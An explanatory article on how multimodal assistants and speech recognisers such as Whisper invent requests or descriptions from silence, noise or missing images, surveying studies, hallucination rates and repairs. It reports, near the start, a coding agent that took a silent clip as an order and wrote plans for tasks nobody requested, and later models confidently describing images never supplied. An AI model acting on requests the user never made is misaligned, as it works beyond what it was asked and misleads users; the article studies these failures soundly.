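# How multimodal assistants invent user requests from silence, noise and ambiguous input

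## What does it mean for an assistant to invent a request?

Multimodal assistants are AI systems that accept speech, images and text, and that reply to the user or carry out tasks. An assistant invents a request when it attributes to the user a request that the input did not contain. This can happen when the assistant receives nothing it can use, because the microphone was muted, an upload failed or the only voice in the room came from a television. A sensible system would say so or stay silent, but some produce a plausible request and answer it. Researchers would class this as a kind of hallucination, their word for fluent output that the input does not support. Unlike a wrong answer, an invented request is an error made before the answering starts, so the system may do the task well even though the user never asked for it.

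In one example, a user of Antigravity, Google's platform for AI agents that write software, was trying out microphones and sent the agent a silent clip. According to the user's post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity hallucinates completely new tasks when it receives empty/silent audio*, the agent "transcribed" the silence as a request for a "minimalist, premium home automation dashboard" with understated animation and a choice of light or dark display. Later, it invented a request to turn a case study into a separate website. It wrote implementation plans and task lists for these projects before the user could stop it. The user added that the requests sounded entirely plausible and even mentioned a "Stitch Loop skill".

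This is one user's account. It includes no logs and does not name the model, and Google had posted no reply in the thread by 1 May 2026. It describes what appeared on the screen, but we cannot determine from it which component failed. A developer of a language-practice app reported a similar problem on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *OpenAI hallucinating to an empty input audio file*. When learners pressed send without having spoken, the developer wrote, the system made up both the learner's message and its own reply.

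### From the microphone to the action

An assistant processes audio through several components before it acts, and almost any of them can introduce a request the user never made. The first is usually voice activity detection, which decides whether audio contains speech. If it classifies a cough or the hum of a fan as speech, every later component processes the sound as speech too. In the sample settings in OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the assistant replies automatically when the detector decides that a turn has ended. In an app with a record button, the user's tap can replace the detector, so a silent clip reaches the later components without being checked for speech.

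The sound then has to reach a language model in some form, and there are two main designs. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a language model answers the transcript; a third component may read the answer aloud. Most practical spoken dialogue systems work this way, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) sets the design out as a chain of probabilities, which in simplified form reads:

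P(transcript | audio), then P(reply | transcript)

The second term does not include the audio, so if the recogniser returns "build me a dashboard" for a silent clip, the language model cannot detect that the clip was silent.

An end-to-end model takes in sound or images directly, with no transcript in between, so its reply depends on the audio itself (P(reply | audio)). *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an audio encoder and a connector convert the clip into audio tokens, units that the language model can process alongside words. The model receives the system's instructions, the audio tokens and any text as one sequence, and predicts each token of its reply from the whole sequence. A silent clip also produces audio tokens, so evidence of the silence reaches the model. This is an advantage over the cascade, but that evidence may not outweigh the surrounding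 text. Images take a similar route through an image encoder. If an image fails to upload, the model may receive only the user's question.

Both designs also rely on a chat template, the marker tokens that show which text comes from the system, the user and the assistant. The template can put the markers of a user's turn around an empty string. The language model then has a formal signal that the user has taken a turn, and it may supply the missing content from whatever else is in its context, such as earlier messages or stored memory. The last component is the tools, functions that let the model write files, send messages or spend money. A tool rarely originates a request, although a model can invent the details it passes to one, such as a date or a recipient. Tools mainly turn an error made earlier in the system into a change in the world. OpenAI gives this as a reason to care about transcripts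 that trigger tool calls.

The word "transcribed" suggests that the dashboard came from a recogniser, but a transcript on a screen is poor evidence of that. OpenAI tells developers that its realtime models take in audio natively and that a separate recogniser produces the displayed text, which developers should treat as "a rough guide". In the forum thread *Gemini Live API*, a developer using Google's voice interface reports saying "My wifi doesn't work" and seeing "My wife isn't well" on the screen, while the model's answer dealt correctly with the wifi.

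In *Introducing Google Antigravity 2.0*, from May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that Antigravity's voice input now transcribes live, "as opposed to collecting the raw audio file to pass into the model". The forum post is older than that release, so the model itself most likely received the silent clip and wrote the transcript. Google has not confirmed this.

The mention of a "Stitch Loop skill" suggests that the invented requests may have drawn on text already in the model's context. Google Labs' *stitch-loop skill* is a set of instructions that teaches agents to build websites step by step. According to Google's guide to Antigravity skills, the model starts with a "menu" of the skills available to it. If this user had installed stitch-loop, its name and description were in the model's context when the silent clip arrived. Both invented tasks were also the kind of interface work the skill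 covers. The post does not list the user's skills, so this is a guess, though a fairly good one.

### Four failures, and ordinary mishearing

The Antigravity report is a case of words invented when there was no speech. Speech recognisers are prone to this. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the phrases that OpenAI's recogniser Whisper most often returns for noise and other sounds without speech. The usual measure is the non-speech hallucination rate, the share of clips without speech for which a recogniser returns any text. *HalluAudio* (2026) describes many end-to-end models also producing fluent, specific transcriptions of a clip with no intelligible speech. *MECAT* (2025) compares several models' accounts of two silent clips. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a small model from Alibaba, reported a voice saying "I'm gonna be a daddy" in one of them,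 whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Qwen3-Omni-Flash found no speech in either. Two clips are too few to estimate rates, but they show that some models can return the right answer. They also make the Antigravity case more puzzling, since Google builds that product around its Gemini models. One possible explanation is that a model can easily answer "nothing" when asked what a clip contains, but not when it is acting as a coding agent waiting for orders.

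In a different kind of failure, the user makes a real request about an input that is missing, such as asking what an X-ray shows when the file never arrived. A mirage is a confident description of an image or other input that was never supplied. *Mirage Probes* (2026) formalises this by comparing a model's answer to question q with image x, written M(x, q), and its answer to the same question without the image, M(∅, q). Mirage behaviour occurs when the second answer still reads as though it were based on an image. Readers cannot rely on the wording to spot a mirage, because in the tests that *MIRAGE* (2026) reports, descriptions of absent images were not noticeably different from descriptions of real ones.

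A request can also be real and seem complete to the user, yet have several readings. "Cancel the meeting" is ambiguous if the calendar holds two. A system that picks one and cancels it has supplied part of the request itself. It could instead ask a clarifying question. Antigravity 2.0 has a command, /grill-me, that makes the agent ask such questions before it builds anything, but the user has to think to invoke it. Sometimes the system creates the ambiguity. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, points out that cascaded systems lose intonation when they convert speech to text, and so do worse when the words alone leave the meaning open.

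The remaining failure is to take speech meant for someone else as a request. The system may recognise every word correctly, and the words may even form an order, but they were not addressed to it. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) tests this on full-duplex models, which listen while they speak. It plays them a second voice on an unrelated topic, made quieter, muffled and echoing to imitate a distant speaker, and checks whether the model responds to it or carries on. Recognising the user's voice would help there, but not in another of the benchmark's cases, where the user speaks to a third person. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) illustrates that case with the words "Hey Grandma...". *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test. Its "Ignore" action succeeds only if the model stays silent during the irrelevant speech and then keeps its content out of the next reply. The second condition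 is a good one because a stray remark that stays in the conversation can be treated as part of a request several turns later.

These cases differ from ordinary mishearing, in which a person does make a request and the system gets some of the words wrong. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) distinguish mishearing from hallucination in recordings of ten older Dutch adults talking to a health chatbot. They attribute mishearings to unclear or confused speech sounds, and reserve "hallucination" for text with no relation in sound or meaning to what the person said. One recogniser turned "goedemiddag" (good afternoon) into "poet hem in oranje", which is nonsense but keeps a little of the sound. Another turned "gaat wel" (it's okay) into a thank-you for watching. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a clearer example of mishearing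 in English, in which "A millimeter roughly equals" becomes "Miller made her roughly".

A person was speaking in all these examples, so whether someone spoke cannot determine whether a request was invented. The examples differ in grounding, the dependence of an output on the input actually received. A mishearing is distorted but still depends on the sound. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, treat fluent hallucination as one possible consequence of losing grounding. But when they disrupted grounding inside two recognisers, the output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent fabrication. Losing grounding is apparently not enough to produce a well-formed sentence, so something else must also be involved.

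### What is left when the signal says nothing

That something is the prior: what a system expects before it looks at the present input, learned from training data or taken from context and stored memory. Bayes' rule states how a prior should combine with evidence:

P(request | signal) ∝ P(signal | request) × P(request)

The last term is the prior. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of receiving this signal if the user had made that request. We multiply the two for every possible request, including "no request", and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

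Suppose an assistant considers three possibilities, with made-up priors of 0.02 for a dashboard, 0.08 for a timer and 0.90 for no request. A clear recording of someone ordering a dashboard might be 5,000 times likelier if the user wants a dashboard than otherwise, which would raise the dashboard's probability to 0.99. Silence from a muted microphone is equally likely under all three possibilities, so it leaves the priors unchanged, and "no request" stays at 0.90. But if the system has no way to answer "no request", the remaining 0.10 is rescaled to 1, and the timer's probability rises to 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8.

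| Possibility | Prior | After a clear order for a dashboard | After a muted microphone | Muted microphone, "no request" unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Timer | 0.08 | under 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| No request | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | – |

The last two columns are based on the same evidence. The system seems confident in the timer only because of the missing option. A system that samples its output, as language models commonly do, would instead produce the dashboard one time in five.

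The behaviour of neural networks often resembles this sum, though they do not carry it out explicitly. Van Dijk and colleagues write that when the audio is noisy, the recogniser's "language prior" generates a transcript from its own distribution instead of from the input. *TAD* (2026) estimates this effect by running an audio model twice, once on the real clip and once on an all-zero waveform of the same length. It treats the second run as an approximate readout of what the model predicts from text and language patterns alone, then favours words that score higher with the real audio than with silence.

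Engineers keep strengthening priors because they are useful. In *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (August 2026), Google says that its recogniser in Antigravity can now use screen context and chat history to get things like file names right. That context should help with a mumbled file name, but it would be nearly all the recogniser had to go on if the clip were silent. The announcement gives error rates for speech but none for silence. Developers can also make "no request" an available answer. OpenAI's transcription prompt does this with a rule for "empty turns" that tells the model to return no text for silence or noise, although an instruction does not ensure that the model will follow it.

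The example leaves out that silence is evidence when the microphone is known to work. If such silence is 50 times more likely when the user wants nothing, the probability of "no request" rises from 0.90 to 0.998. A tap on a record button makes a request more likely, because people who record a message usually mean to say something. If the tap lowered the prior for "no request" to 0.10 and the other two options kept their proportions, a muted microphone would leave the timer at 0.72, even with every option available. That might be a fair estimate of what the user wanted, but the timer request would still be invented, even if the guess were correct, because the clip did not contain it.

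In this situation the assistant should abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the input does not settle the matter. Saying "I couldn't hear you" delays the user by a few seconds. A system that abstains too readily makes the opposite error, over-refusal, which means abstaining when the input was sufficient. This is most likely to affect people with quiet voices, strong accents or cheap microphones.

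## Why do speech recognisers write words when nobody is speaking?

A speech recogniser abstains by returning an empty transcript. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is bad at this, and most research on the problem has focused on it. It is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that one version, large-v3, is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. Given 42 clips of near-silence, that version wrote words for 61.9% of them and at least a punctuation mark for every one.

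### From sound to text, one token at a time

Whisper, described by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text. It works on 30-second windows and pads shorter clips to that length. For each window it computes a spectrogram, a grid of numbers for the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder turns the 3,000 columns into 1,500 vectors, lists of numbers that describe each moment of the sound in the context of the rest. A silent window also yields 1,500 vectors, so the decoder always receives input.

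The decoder writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole transcript is a product:

P(transcript | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | token 1, audio) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, audio) × …

At every step the decoder gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and in the simplest setting the software picks the most likely one. One token marks the end of the transcript, and the decoder returns nothing only if it ranks that token above every word at the first step. If it ranks "thank" higher, the next step depends on "thank" as well as on the audio, and "you" becomes a likely continuation whatever the audio contains. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model" and suspect that it accounts for part of Whisper's robustness. The decoder can fill in a word drowned out by noise, and in the same way it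 can produce a sentence that nobody spoke.

OpenAI trained Whisper's decoder to produce a special no-speech marker for windows without speech, and the software uses the marker's probability as a no-speech score. Because the score proved unreliable on its own, the software discards a window only if the score is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of less than 0.37.

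As a made-up example of an invention getting past this rule, suppose the decoder gives "thank" a probability of 0.45, "you" 0.95 and the end marker 0.90. The average of the three logarithms is about −0.32, so the software keeps "thank you" even if the no-speech score is 0.99. Short stock phrases should pass easily, because only their first word is in much doubt. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that inventions often pass both tests, with confident text and a low no-speech score.

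### Invented passages in recorded interviews

The first large outside study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's hosted Whisper service in April and May 2023 on 13,140 recordings of people talking. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Each was about one sentence long and lasted ten seconds on average.

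The team ran each recording through the recogniser twice, because invented text tends to change from run to run. They picked out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more than the person had said, then checked these by hand. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second with instructions about egg wash. The team confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of the total. Their search would have missed any invention that came out the same both times, so the true rate was probably higher.

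Researchers judged the invented text harmful in 38% of the 312 affected transcripts. Some of it described violence or contained sexual innuendo. Some made up names, family relationships or illnesses, or imitated a broadcaster. For example, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" after "Cinderella danced with the prince and..."

These errors are most worrying in hospitals. Koenecke and colleagues list medical care among the high-stakes uses of speech-to-text, and warn that an invented passage in a patient's notes could list drugs that nobody prescribed. In one of their transcripts, a man said that his wife had made him a doctor's appointment, and Whisper added a question about what kind of handicap "she" had. The recordings were research interviews, however, so we cannot tell from the 1.4% how often notes of real consultations contain inventions.

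Inventions appeared in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the comparison group. Pauses may explain part of the gap. On average, 41% of a recording by someone with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the other group. In a regression that also accounted for age, sex, number of words and several other factors, recordings with a larger voiceless share were more likely to contain inventions. The effect was modest, with the study's coefficient implying that an increase from 15% to 41% raises the odds by about 28%. Recordings with more words were also more likely to contain inventions, so pauses cannot be the only explanation.

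These figures are out of date. When the team sent the 187 recordings again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. The same recordings had done so in 312 of 374 runs that spring. The drop is too large to be due to chance, and the team attributes it to an update to Whisper in late November. Zolkepli's test on near-silence shows that the update did not fix the downloadable models.

### What Whisper writes for noise and silence

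In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański and colleagues tested Whisper on audio without speech, so any text it produced was invented. They assembled 301,317 sound files, most of them from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, and added artificial noise and pure silence. They used the files' labels to exclude voices, singing and music. Whisper large-v3 returned words or numbers for 121,378 of the files, or 40.3%.

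A few phrases dominated:

| Text returned | Share of all inventions |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| the | 2.50% |
| you | 2.24% |
| oh | 1.83% |
| okay | 0.94% |
| I'm sorry | 0.77% |
| oh my god | 0.69% |
| I'm not sure what I'm doing here | 0.54% |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.46% |

None of these is a request, and a voice assistant that receives "thanks for watching" will probably do no damage. An invented "okay" is riskier, because it would look like permission if the assistant had just asked whether to delete a file.

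Whisper produced 41,231 different texts, and all but 1,270 of them appeared only once. These one-off texts make up about a third of the inventions. Another 9.1% of inventions involved looping, in which the decoder keeps repeating a fragment, as in "City of New York City of New York". Looping fits the step-by-step account above, since the decoder predicts each token from text that includes the earlier repetitions.

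The length of a clip affected how often Whisper returned text more than the kind of sound did. The team took 200 sounds and cut or repeated them to set lengths. Whisper returned text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at twenty and 62.3% at thirty. Across six categories of sound, from animals to background noise, the rate varied only between 31% and 49%. The same sound often led to different text at different lengths, so the sound alone does not determine what Whisper writes. The one-second result is a problem for apps with a record button, because an accidental tap produces a clip that short.

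Barański and colleagues also added silence or noise to 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Both caused inventions at similar rates (17.1% of files for silence and 21.1% for noise), but the inventions differed in kind. With silence, 67.5% of the detected inventions contained a stock phrase from the team's list. With noise, only 21.6% did, and most of the rest were loops. This is roughly what we would expect if the text comes from the prior, because silence contains nothing that could steer the decoder away from its most probable phrases.

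### Why published rates differ

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, write the non-speech hallucination rate as a formula:

Hallucination rate = (number of transcripts longer than zero) / (total number of clips without speech)

Researchers disagree about what counts as the transcript. Three teams have tested Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short recordings of city sounds such as engines and jackhammers. Wang and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 99.97%, and Aparin and colleagues reported 95.98%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) reported 76.08% in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*.

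The rates most likely differ because each team treated the no-speech score differently. Wang and colleagues describe no filter and count any text. Aparin and colleagues apply OpenAI's two-part rule. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discard every clip with a score above 0.6, regardless of the text's confidence score. The rates also depend on whether punctuation counts. On 1,168 clips of other sounds, Zolkepli found that large-v3 returned words for 89.9% and some output for 100%. Barański and colleagues excluded transcripts made up only of symbols, which helps to explain why their 40.3% is so much lower. A rate therefore means little unless we know the clips, the counting rule and the settings. For a voice assistant, the useful rate is how often words pass all the filters and reach the language model.

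### Do the inventions come from subtitles?

Phrases like "thanks for watching" suggest that the inventions come from subtitles in the training data. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and the accompanying transcripts. Online transcripts are often subtitles, which can contain text that nobody speaks, such as a translator's credit over the closing music. OpenAI cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the part of the transcript that fell within it. If a video ended with 30 seconds of music and a credit, that segment would have taught the decoder to write a credit when it received music.

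Whisper produces such phrases in many languages. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) quotes an interview transcript that ends with "Untertitel von…" (subtitles by…) and a name. Zolkepli lists a Russian phrase meaning "to be continued" and the Malay "terima kasih kerana menonton" (thank you for watching). In Koenecke and colleagues' study, one English speaker's transcript ended by thanking viewers in Chinese. Another example is the Dutch "gaat wel" that Whisper transcribed as a thank-you for watching.

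These outputs are well documented, but the explanation for them is an inference. OpenAI released the models and the code to run them but not the training data, so outside researchers cannot count how many silent segments were paired with a credit. Aparin and colleagues therefore say only that such audio "may be paired with arbitrary text". Koenecke and colleagues point to reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4, but these reports concern the use of Whisper's output and do not show that Whisper itself was trained on YouTube subtitles.

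The best support comes from a different quirk. Early versions of Whisper tended to write plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers. Radford and colleagues traced this to training transcripts that name the person speaking, which a model can rarely work out from 30 seconds of sound. They briefly retrained the models on transcripts without these names, and the behaviour disappeared. This shows that Whisper can learn from its training transcripts to write things that are not in the audio. The equivalent test for subtitle credits would be to remove them from the original data and train again, which only OpenAI could do.

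Another explanation is that Whisper was trained on too few examples of silence with an empty transcript. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) proposes this hypothesis and adds 100 hours of audio without speech to the training data of a Swedish version. OpenAI did train Whisper on segments without speech, but at a reduced rate. The two explanations are compatible, since the training data could contain little silence, some of it labelled with credits.

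Neither explanation covers every case. In Wang and colleagues' test, Whisper returned "so" for 55.2% of the city sounds, which does not look like a subtitle credit. Some invented text continues the conversation instead of repeating a stock phrase. In one Swiss German interview, a woman spoke about her mother's death, and the transcript included the invented words "My wife, whom I loved so much". The baking instructions after "peanut butter" are similar. In these cases the prior seems to come from the preceding words as well as from training. Such inventions are more dangerous for an assistant, because a sentence that fits the topic is easier to mistake for a request than a thank-you to viewers is.

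### Repairs and what they cost

Engineers can remove silence before decoding, change how the decoder works, retrain it or clean up the text afterwards. The table gives results for large-v3. The second column is the share of clips without speech that still received text. The third is the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The teams used different clips and counting rules, so only rows from the same team can be compared.

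| Repair | Non-speech clips given text | Word error rate on clear speech | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech detection before decoding | 47.2% → 5.2% | 4.1% → 2.7% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| No-speech threshold lowered from 0.6 to 0.5 | 47.2% → 46.0% | 4.1% → 4.2% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| Projection on suspicious clips only | 47.2% → 4.1% | 4.1% → 6.2% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
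| Projection on every clip | 47.2% → 0.9% | 4.1% → 13.0% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| Three attention heads switched off | 99.97% → 24.1% | 2.1% → 3.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Three attention heads retrained | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.1% → 2.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Steering the encoder | 86.9% → 27.3% | 2.1% → 3.7% | Aparin and colleagues |
| Retraining on silence and spoken stock phrases | 99.9% → 47.8% | 3.5% → 4.1% | Zolkepli |

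**Speech detection.** The simplest fix is to run a separate voice activity detector and pass on only the parts it classifies as speech. In the table, this leaves nearly as little invented text as the best projection setting that keeps errors in check, and it improves accuracy on clear speech. Barański and colleagues measured a larger gain on speech surrounded by noise. Invented text had pushed the word error rate to 104.8%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. The Silero detector cut the rate to 8.0%, while WebRTC, an older detector, cut it only to 68.3%.

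Voice detectors can remove faint speech along with silence. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues had one speaker whisper 16 messages. Whisper's error rate on them rose from 10.1% to 51.4% when Silero dropped the audio it classified as silence. Detectors also let some noise through. Wang and colleagues cite a test on environmental sounds in which Silero classified only 61% of clips correctly. Whisper still needs a detector, though. In *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a study of sound monitoring in assisted living, three detectors all classified the same 138 stretches of audio as containing no speech, and Whisper wrote words for 94.9% of them.

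Barański and colleagues also built a filter that runs after decoding. It removes repeated loops of text, then deletes any phrase on a list of frequent inventions. To avoid deleting things people really say, they listed a phrase only if it appeared more than four times in their non-speech tests and a separate language model scored it as sufficiently improbable in English. On the noisy speech, the filter cut the word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1%, or to 6.5% when combined with Silero.

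The study also reports that no detected inventions remained after filtering, but this was inevitable because the team detected inventions by looking for loops and phrases on the same list it used for filtering. "Thank you", the most common invention, was left off the list because it is such an ordinary phrase. Developers of assistants face the same difficulty with "okay" and "yes". When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used a shorter list of their own, the average rate of inventions on non-speech clips fell only from 47.2% to 44.1%. The rate hardly changed on the city sounds. Their list did not include "so", which Wang and colleagues had found to be the usual output for those sounds.

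A developer can also lower the no-speech score at which the software discards a clip. Lowering this threshold barely helped large-v3, although Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did not test values below 0.5. It worked better on the smaller "medium" model, where lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the average rate from 29.5% to 13.1% and raised the share of real speech wrongly discarded only from 0.14% to 0.80%.

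When Whisper transcribes a long recording, the software can give the decoder the previous window's transcript as context. This helps with ambiguous words, but it also lets an invention in one window influence the next. Switching off this context should stop the spread, with a small average loss of accuracy. In Radford and colleagues' tests on seven sets of long recordings, adding previous text lowered the mean word error rate from 10.2% to 10.0%, though the effect ranged from an improvement of 1.3 points on one set to a deterioration of 1.6 on another. Those tests measured accuracy on speech, so they do not show how many inventions the switch prevents. It cannot help with a single short clip, because there is no previous window.

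**Retraining attention heads.** An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier information to use at each step. Whisper's decoder has 20 in each layer. Wang and colleagues switched off one head position at a time, across all layers, and measured the rate on city sounds. Three positions stood out, and switching off all three cut the rate to 24.1%. They then switched the three back on and retrained only those heads, on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, had a rate of 15.5% and almost the same accuracy on audiobooks as the original. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way cut the rate to 0.01%, but the word error rate reached 100%.

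That last result shows that a model trained on silence alone may learn to write nothing, whatever it receives. This problem does not always show up in audiobook tests. Zolkepli retrained large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without synthetic speech containing the stock phrases. Without that speech, most of the models kept their accuracy on English audiobooks, but the share of spoken stock phrases they recovered fell from 69.8% to about 60% or less. A Malay version of Whisper trained by another group wrote words for only 16.7% of the near-silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of the spoken phrases.

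Wang and colleagues tested Calm-Whisper's accuracy only on audiobooks, so it may lose more accuracy on other kinds of speech than the table shows. Retraining just three heads may limit that loss, but this is hard to check because the team has not published the model.

With the spoken phrases included in training, Zolkepli's best model did better on both measures, writing words for 2.4% of the near-silent clips and recovering 82.7% of the phrases. But it still wrote words for nearly half of a set of real recordings without speech, and its accuracy across 58 languages got worse. Even so, it seems right that a model should be trained on spoken examples of "thank you" to transcribe as well as silence to leave blank.

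**Projecting out a "hallucination space".** Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala change the decoder's internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way) without any retraining. They first ran Whisper on clips without speech and recorded the activations at one layer. Some clips had led to invented text and others to a correctly empty transcript. The team subtracted one group's activations from the other's and used a standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, to find the few directions in which the two differed most. For large-v3 they kept four directions. When Whisper runs, the software removes the part of each activation that lies along them:

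h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the original activation, the rows of B are the four directions, and α sets how much of h's component along those directions to remove. Setting α = 1, as for large-v3, removes all of it. This raises the no-speech score on clips without speech, so the usual threshold discards more of them.

The method also discards more than a tenth of real speech when applied to every clip. The team therefore recommends a gated version, which first runs Whisper normally and applies the projection only if the no-speech score is at least 0.05. That version wrongly discards 2.9% of clear speech, up from almost none. The team suggests flagging doubtful clips for a second look instead of deleting them, which an assistant could do by asking the user to repeat the request. But by the team's own figures, ordinary speech detection leaves only slightly more inventions (5.2% against 4.1%),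 discards none of the audiobook speech and results in fewer errors in the speech that is transcribed. Projection's main attraction is that it needs no separate detector.

**Steering the encoder.** Aparin and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the encoder's activations to predict, better than chance, which non-speech clips would lead to invented words. Signs of the problem are therefore present before the decoder writes anything. The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once, and shifted the ten features most closely linked to inventions. The effect on English was moderate, but the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9.3% to 59.9%. The autoencoder was probably part of the cause, because the team believes its training data contained no Chinese speech.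 As it stands, the method is unsuitable for a multilingual assistant.

Speech detection has the best evidence of these repairs for an assistant that people speak to at normal volume. Relying on it alone is risky, however, because safeguards outside the model are easy to lose. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, popular software for running models on servers, offers neither Whisper's no-speech threshold nor its switch for previous text. A developer who moves Whisper to such a system may lose both without noticing. Retraining avoids this because it changes the model itself.

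### Other recognisers

Whisper is not the only recogniser with this problem, although early evidence suggested that it might be. Koenecke and colleagues ran 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable invented text and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the result shows only that the other services did not fail in the same places.

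Later tests found that other recognisers also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not the Whisper model, used a set of noise recordings for which the correct output is no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, two recent Chinese recognisers, each returned text for 25.2% of the recordings, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. The study's own model, designed to account for uncertainty in the signal, returned text for 4.5%. These rates are far below Whisper's on city sounds, but the clips were different, so we cannot use them to rank these systems against Whisper.

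*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared recognisers on partly missing speech by masking parts of recordings and counting the extra words each one inserted. Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365, NVIDIA's Canary 4,552 and a Qwen3 model 1,353. About a third of Whisper's insertions were repetitions, compared with 3% of Qwen3's. Qwen3's insertions mostly completed a sentence or swapped in different content. Qwen3 did better overall, but an invented sentence ending is harder for a user to spot than a repeated phrase.

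The design of the decoder may also matter. Wang and colleagues ran Whisper and an older type of recogniser, Conformer-CTC, on the same city sounds. Whisper returned text for 99.97% of the clips and Conformer-CTC for 13.5%. A recogniser of the older type labels each short slice of sound separately, and can label a slice "blank". It does not base each word on earlier words, so one wrong word does not lead to a sentence. This fits the account of the decoder above, but the two models also had different training data, so the test cannot separate the effects of design and training.

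Commercial services are harder to judge. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven systems in October and November 2026, nine of them run by their providers, but included only ten clips without speech. That is too few to rank the systems by how often they invent text.

The same study shows why a test of silence should also include quiet speech. Zoom's recogniser and OpenAI's newer GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate on normal English, 7.4% and 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's left out 28% of the words and OpenAI's left out 1%.

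## Do models notice when the sound or image they are asked about is missing?

Unlike a speech recogniser, which only transcribes its input, a model that takes in sound or images directly usually also receives a question. That question can refer to something missing, such as a scan that failed to upload. Many models answer anyway, and small changes in wording can make this much more common.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

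*MIRAGE*, a Stanford University study, separates mirages from ordinary hallucination, in which a model gets a detail of a real input wrong, such as reporting a bicycle that is not in a photo of a street. In a mirage, the model makes up the whole input, for example by describing a street when it received no photo, and whatever it adds later depends on that invention. A mirage can still lead to the right answer, so checking answers will not always reveal one.

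To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that are not provided. The questions cover 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, newspapers, circuit diagrams and satellite views. The researchers sent them as plain text with no further instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to any question that also made sense without one, such as a question about the phase of the moon. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

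The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported that a Texas number plate read "BYR 3342" and that a crowd contained exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with convincing detail. All these models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones in the study, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

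The rates rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", which evaluators often use. The instruction is meant to keep a model's answers close to the image, but it also implied that an image existed, which strengthened the models' expectation of one.

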